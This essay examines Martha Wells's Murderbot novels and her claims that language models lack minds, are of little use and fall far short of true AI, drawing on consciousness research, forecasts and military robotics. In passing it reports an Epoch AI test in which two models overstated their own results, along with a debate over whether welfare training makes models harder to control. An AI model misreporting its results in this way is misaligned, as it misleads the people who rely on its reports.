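The books explain why a machine would have Wells's troubles. She told Scientific American that Murderbot is subject to anxiety and depression because it relies on human neural tissue. ART has no such tissue and doesn't suffer from them. Murderbot can therefore be literally anxious, as a person is, and still be a manufactured being. Wells told Liptak that it gets little pleasure from its organic parts and would rather be rid of them.

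The neural tissue explanation is incomplete because, as Wells goes on to mention, ART has also had a much easier life. Comparing it with Murderbot therefore can't show whether tissue or experience matters more. Three is also a SecUnit, with the same kind of body and the same history of control, but it is sociable and thought of the two SecUnits it used to work with as its friends. Wells told Wendell that Murderbot's anxiety makes it unsuited to leading a SecUnit revolution, while Three might well organise one. Neural tissue seems to make anxiety possible but not inevitable, much as it does in humans.

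Murderbot dislikes the idea that its feelings belong to one part of it and its abilities to another. *Life Lessons from a Murderbot* quotes its remark, "It's wrong to think of a construct as half bot, half human." It says this makes the halves sound separate, when Murderbot is one confused whole.

ART has feelings even though it has no organic tissue. It worries about its crew's safety. In *Artificial Condition* it watches serials with Murderbot and relies on Murderbot's reactions to make sense of the emotions in them. When a major character dies, ART is so upset that Murderbot has to pause the show for several minutes.

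## How does Wells separate her fictional machines from today's AI?

In 2025 Scientific American asked Wells whether today's AI, such as ChatGPT, should count as a person. "Murderbot is a machine intelligence, and ChatGPT is not," she answered. She said that a large language model matches patterns of words, that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing label for it, and that the real thing was probably "years and years and years away".

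At the 2024 Williamson Lectureship, Wells told the audience that ChatGPT wasn't "any more sentient than a coffee mug". The event's theme was "Oh, the (In)Humanity", and it included discussions of AI and robots, according to Locus' *2024 Williamson Lectureship* (2024). In her *New Scientist* essay, Wells compared chatbots to a coffee cup, called them "a good deal less useful" for anything except generating spam, and objected to the energy and water they use. In 2026, when Wendell mentioned that AI threatened the jobs of people who make television, Wells said that language models "mostly can't really do what they're purported to be doing", then added, "Fictional AI is great!"

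Wells used to apply the word "AI" more loosely, including to systems that would not need a mind to do harm. In *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction, Fact, and Our Dreams for the Future* (Wilde, Older, Wells and colleagues, 2020), a discussion among six science fiction writers, she worried that an AI moderator could pick up racism and misogyny from the users it was supposed to moderate. She also mentioned a television comedy in which the AI running a company's lifts recognises only white employees.

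Wells has recently claimed that language models have no minds, that they match patterns and are of little use, that true AI is many years off, and that companies borrowed the name and appeal of fictional AI to sell something else. A person could accept the first claim and reject the second, and the two rest on quite different evidence.

### Are language models sentient?

Most specialists would probably agree with Wells that today's language models aren't sentient, though many would be less sure than she is. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took several scientific theories of consciousness and worked out what each would require of a machine. According to one theory, a mind is conscious when many specialised processes share a workspace that broadcasts its contents to all of them. The group looked for features like this in existing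 systems. Their analysis suggested that no current AI was conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features.

In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch expects millions of people to mistakenly credit chatbots with human-like feelings because chatbots imitate them so well. He also worries that we could miss a form of consciousness very unlike ours, which he thinks AI might develop, and he considers the science too immature to say whether it has. Asking a chatbot doesn't settle much, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings and could describe them fluently whether it had any or not.

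Readers know that Murderbot is sentient because Wells made it so and lets them follow its thoughts. If somebody found its diary in real life, the diary alone wouldn't show that its author was sentient. A language model could write pages of funny, anxious first-person narration, and they would be very weak evidence that it felt anxious.

Wells can't rule out consciousness in language models just because they have no living tissue, since ART has none either. Some scientists would rule it out in both. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Wells makes a narrower claim. She told Scientific American that today's algorithms don't have a sentient individual intelligence "at this time", which leaves open the possibility that a later machine will.

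AI companies also disagree about whether to protect their models' welfare. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had banned sustained and needless cruelty towards them while saying it was highly uncertain whether they had moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because training models to believe their welfare matters would, in his view, make them very hard to control.

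Wells is probably right about ChatGPT, but comparing it to a coffee mug makes the question sound easier than it is, because nobody has to consult theories of consciousness to decide whether a mug is conscious.

### Are they useful for anything but spam?

"Pattern matching" is a fair but incomplete description of how language models work. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by rewarding correct answers. The term "pattern matching" also doesn't indicate how much a model can do.

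In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, since 1859. Understanding AI covered the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The day after the release, following several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

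People can accept Claude's proof as valid without believing that Claude understood it or enjoyed finding it. Wells's joke about usefulness was an exaggeration when she made it and is now wrong.

Wells's remark to Wendell is easier to defend because it compares the models with what their sellers promise. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Models also still produce exaggerated accounts of their own successes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both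 models' reports overstated their results.

An office manager who bought an AI product and got little from it has a reasonable complaint, but only about that product in that office. The word "mostly" is too strong for systems that can also do research mathematics.

Wells also says that companies are using AI to take people's jobs. This can happen even if AI can't do much, because an employer can replace someone with a machine that does the job badly. A commenter on Freethought Blogs suggests that companies promise too much for AI mainly so that they can sack workers. As the models improve, more workers will face competition from machines that do their jobs well.

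### How far off is "true" AI?

Wells's estimate depends on what she means by AI. If she means a system with broadly human abilities, several prominent researchers expect one soon. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By this he means roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks most people can. His co-founder Demis Hassabis sets a higher standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he expects AGI within two to three years.

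Both men work for a company that is trying to build it, so it is sensible to discount their views somewhat. But Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while independent experts, professional-level forecasters and the public had all expected too little.

Wells, however, was talking about sentience, and there is no comparable record of sentience forecasts. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers roughly estimated the chance that the models of the time were conscious at below 10%. He thought a chance of 25% or more would be reasonable for more elaborate successors within a decade. Nobody can score this forecast properly without an agreed test for consciousness.

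A machine could be capable without being sentient. In the 2024 essay *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, Walton mentions Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*, whose aliens are intelligent but have no experiences. A machine like that could do most human jobs and still not meet Wells's definition of true AI. She would be right to deny it personhood, but anyone who took "true AI is years away" as reassurance about their job would have misunderstood her.

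### The name and the minds people see

The term "artificial intelligence" is much older than the products Wells dislikes. John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a 1955 proposal for a summer research project. They defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. ChatGPT easily meets that definition, which doesn't mention sentience.

Wells's suspicion of the name has some basis, though. McCarthy later recalled that he invented it while trying to raise money for the project from a charitable foundation, so it was part of a sales pitch from the start.

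Wells told Scientific American that fictional AIs had "probably" helped convince people that such machines were possible and already here. She wondered if this had helped "the whole scam of AI" get a foothold. Companies have used the association. When OpenAI introduced a talking version of ChatGPT in 2024, its chief executive Sam Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system.

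Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans for *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), and about two thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT has conscious experience. The more often respondents used ChatGPT, the more experience they tended to attribute to it. The survey can't show whether respondents got the idea from science fiction, from talking to ChatGPT, or from somewhere else.

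Wells's own explanation relies less on fiction. She thinks the habit of treating responsive objects as people is "kind of baked into us" and that corporations take advantage of it. In the 2020 discussion, the novelist Naomi Kritzer pointed out that computers had been fooling some people since ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that was "not even a particularly good fake". ELIZA mostly turned users' statements back into questions. Wells had watched people argue online with very simple bots, and she doubted that people could tell a more sophisticated AI from a person.

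Fiction may still make it more respectable to confuse conversational skill with inner experience. Walton discusses Holli Mintzer's story *Tomorrow Is Waiting* (2011), in which a student accidentally creates a sentient Kermit the Frog. Her teacher calls Kermit close to sentient because he can answer questions nobody prepared him for. The student feels guilty about showing him off, as if he had feelings. Walton objects that the story uses one word for both the skill and the experience. Kermit has both, so the story won't correct readers who already confuse the two in real chatbots.

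Murderbot is less likely to cause this particular confusion, because it would much rather not talk to anyone.

### The soldiers who ran away

Wells illustrates the habit best in her 2024 lecture, parts of which Freethought Blogs reproduces. She had seen a documentary about the program that created the huge battles in the *Lord of the Rings* films. She said the film-makers had to adjust it because the "pixel people" kept running away from each other instead of fighting. It was tempting to think the program had "decided people hurting each other was wrong".

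Stephen Regelous wrote the program, called Massive, for the films. It gives every figure in a crowd its own rules, which determine what the figure can see and hear, how fast it runs and how aggressive it is. A commenter on the blog quotes a description of it from *Digital Actors in Rings Can Think*, a 2002 Wired article. The film-makers recorded stunt actors ducking, charging and swinging weapons so that the figures could copy their movements. The rules use fuzzy logic, which means a condition can be partly true. For example, a soldier can be somewhat crowded and fairly close to an enemy, and its response will reflect both. Once the animator starts the battle, each figure responds to its own surroundings.

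Regelous told Wired that the first test battle had 1,000 silver figures and 1,000 golden ones, and that "several guys" ran for the hills. In Wells's version, all of them ran.

The commenter also repeats another internet user's explanation. A tightly packed soldier could either follow the one in front or move toward open space. For soldiers at the edge of the army, most of the open space was behind them, away from the enemy. One would head for it, a neighbour would follow, and soon a whole line of orcs was in flight. This account is second-hand and may not be exactly what happened in the test, but it shows how rules about crowding can produce a retreat without representing fear or a moral objection to war. The animators could correct the retreat by changing the weight of each option.

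People see decisions in figures far less lifelike than Massive's soldiers. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from each other. Massive's soldiers had human bodies and the movements of real stuntmen, and they did what many viewers would do in a battle.

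Wells contrasted this with Murderbot's decision not to go on a killing spree. In the passage Grossberg quotes, she said it "makes a choice to do something else", which is to "half-ass its job" and watch its shows. She thought humans who made the same choice were probably one reason the species still exists. The fleeing orc also avoids fighting, but it has no preference about the matter, whereas Murderbot has a strong one.

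Massive proves that something can look like a choice when nobody is choosing, but it doesn't prove that this is what happens in every other program, including ChatGPT. The film-makers wrote Massive's rules and could find the one responsible for a retreat. Nobody writes a language model's rules that way. Training produces billions of numerical settings, and researchers can explain only parts of what those settings do.

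### Readers who apply the books to real machines

In Charlie Jane Anders's *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026), Anders complains that whenever she mentions a fictional AI of her own, people ask how it comments on ChatGPT. The writer Ted Chiang suggests that authors who want to avoid this confusion set the story in the distant future or another world, or explain carefully how its machines work. He concedes that no author can "adjust for readers who are arbitrarily bad at reading". Wells had set the Murderbot books in the distant future years before ChatGPT existed, so far ahead that fans have tried and failed to work out a date. Interviewers still ask her about chatbots.

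Some people apply the books to real machines without misreading them. Around 2019, John Amble interviewed Wells for a podcast from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. The episode grew out of a conference organised by the Army's Mad Scientist programme, which studies future warfare. In its introduction, the institute calls the series "a powerful tool" for thinking about robots and AI on the battlefield, including how soldiers will relate to machines that take over more of their physical and mental work.

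Those questions arise whether or not the machine has a mind. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 American bomb disposal specialists for a 2013 study and found that some named their robots and felt angry or sad when an explosion destroyed one, even though they knew the robots were tools. A commander might reasonably worry that such a soldier would take a risk to save a robot, and telling the soldier that the robot isn't sentient wouldn't help much.

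Slocombe and Dennis compare the governor module with computer science research on programs that judge whether a machine's actions are ethical. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor" for military robots, which would check a planned attack against the laws of war and block it if it broke them. Arkin's device would not need to cause pain. The company in Wells's books can control SecUnits by hurting them only because they can suffer, which is also why using the module is wrong. An engineer who borrows the idea for a machine without feelings avoids that moral problem but still has to ask who sets the rules and who might tamper with them.

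Wells's distinction therefore doesn't answer the military readers, and she may not want it to. In the 2020 discussion, she was asked about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, and said the issue would become "even more urgent". Her distinction does rule out any hope that a real armed robot would protect people for Murderbot's reasons. Murderbot complains, but it saves its clients because it cares what happens to them.

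Walton has a more uncomfortable objection to stories about sympathetic machines. He asks readers to imagine living near daily massacres and discovering a popular kind of story that invites them to empathise with the murderers' weapons. In these stories, the weapons have inner lives and struggle for recognition much as the victims do. Walton is thinking partly of AI in warfare but mainly of the AI industry's slower harms, such as inequality, its demand for minerals and its contribution to climate change, which he says science fiction about AI generally ignores.

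Walton never mentions Wells or Murderbot, but a lovable security robot with guns in its arms fits his parable closely. Wells could reply that Murderbot doesn't depict machine learning and that she was writing about slavery. Walton expects this defence. He agrees that many AI stories are really about capitalism, racism or colonialism, but says nobody should assume science fiction deals with those subjects well either. His example is Annalee Newitz's *The Blue Fairy's Manifesto*, a robot story about organising workers that he thinks reduces to "banal liberal platitudes".

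The distinction between Murderbot and ChatGPT isn't enough to answer Walton, who asks what the stories leave out. The books provide a better answer. In *All Systems Red*, Murderbot's job includes recording its clients' conversations so that the company can search them for anything it can sell. Wells similarly complains that language models take "all your data" and feed it to an algorithm. She also shows corporations using SecUnits to guard indentured workers, the people the weapon endangers. The stories in Walton's parable leave those people out, but Murderbot remembers them and is ashamed of some of its old jobs.
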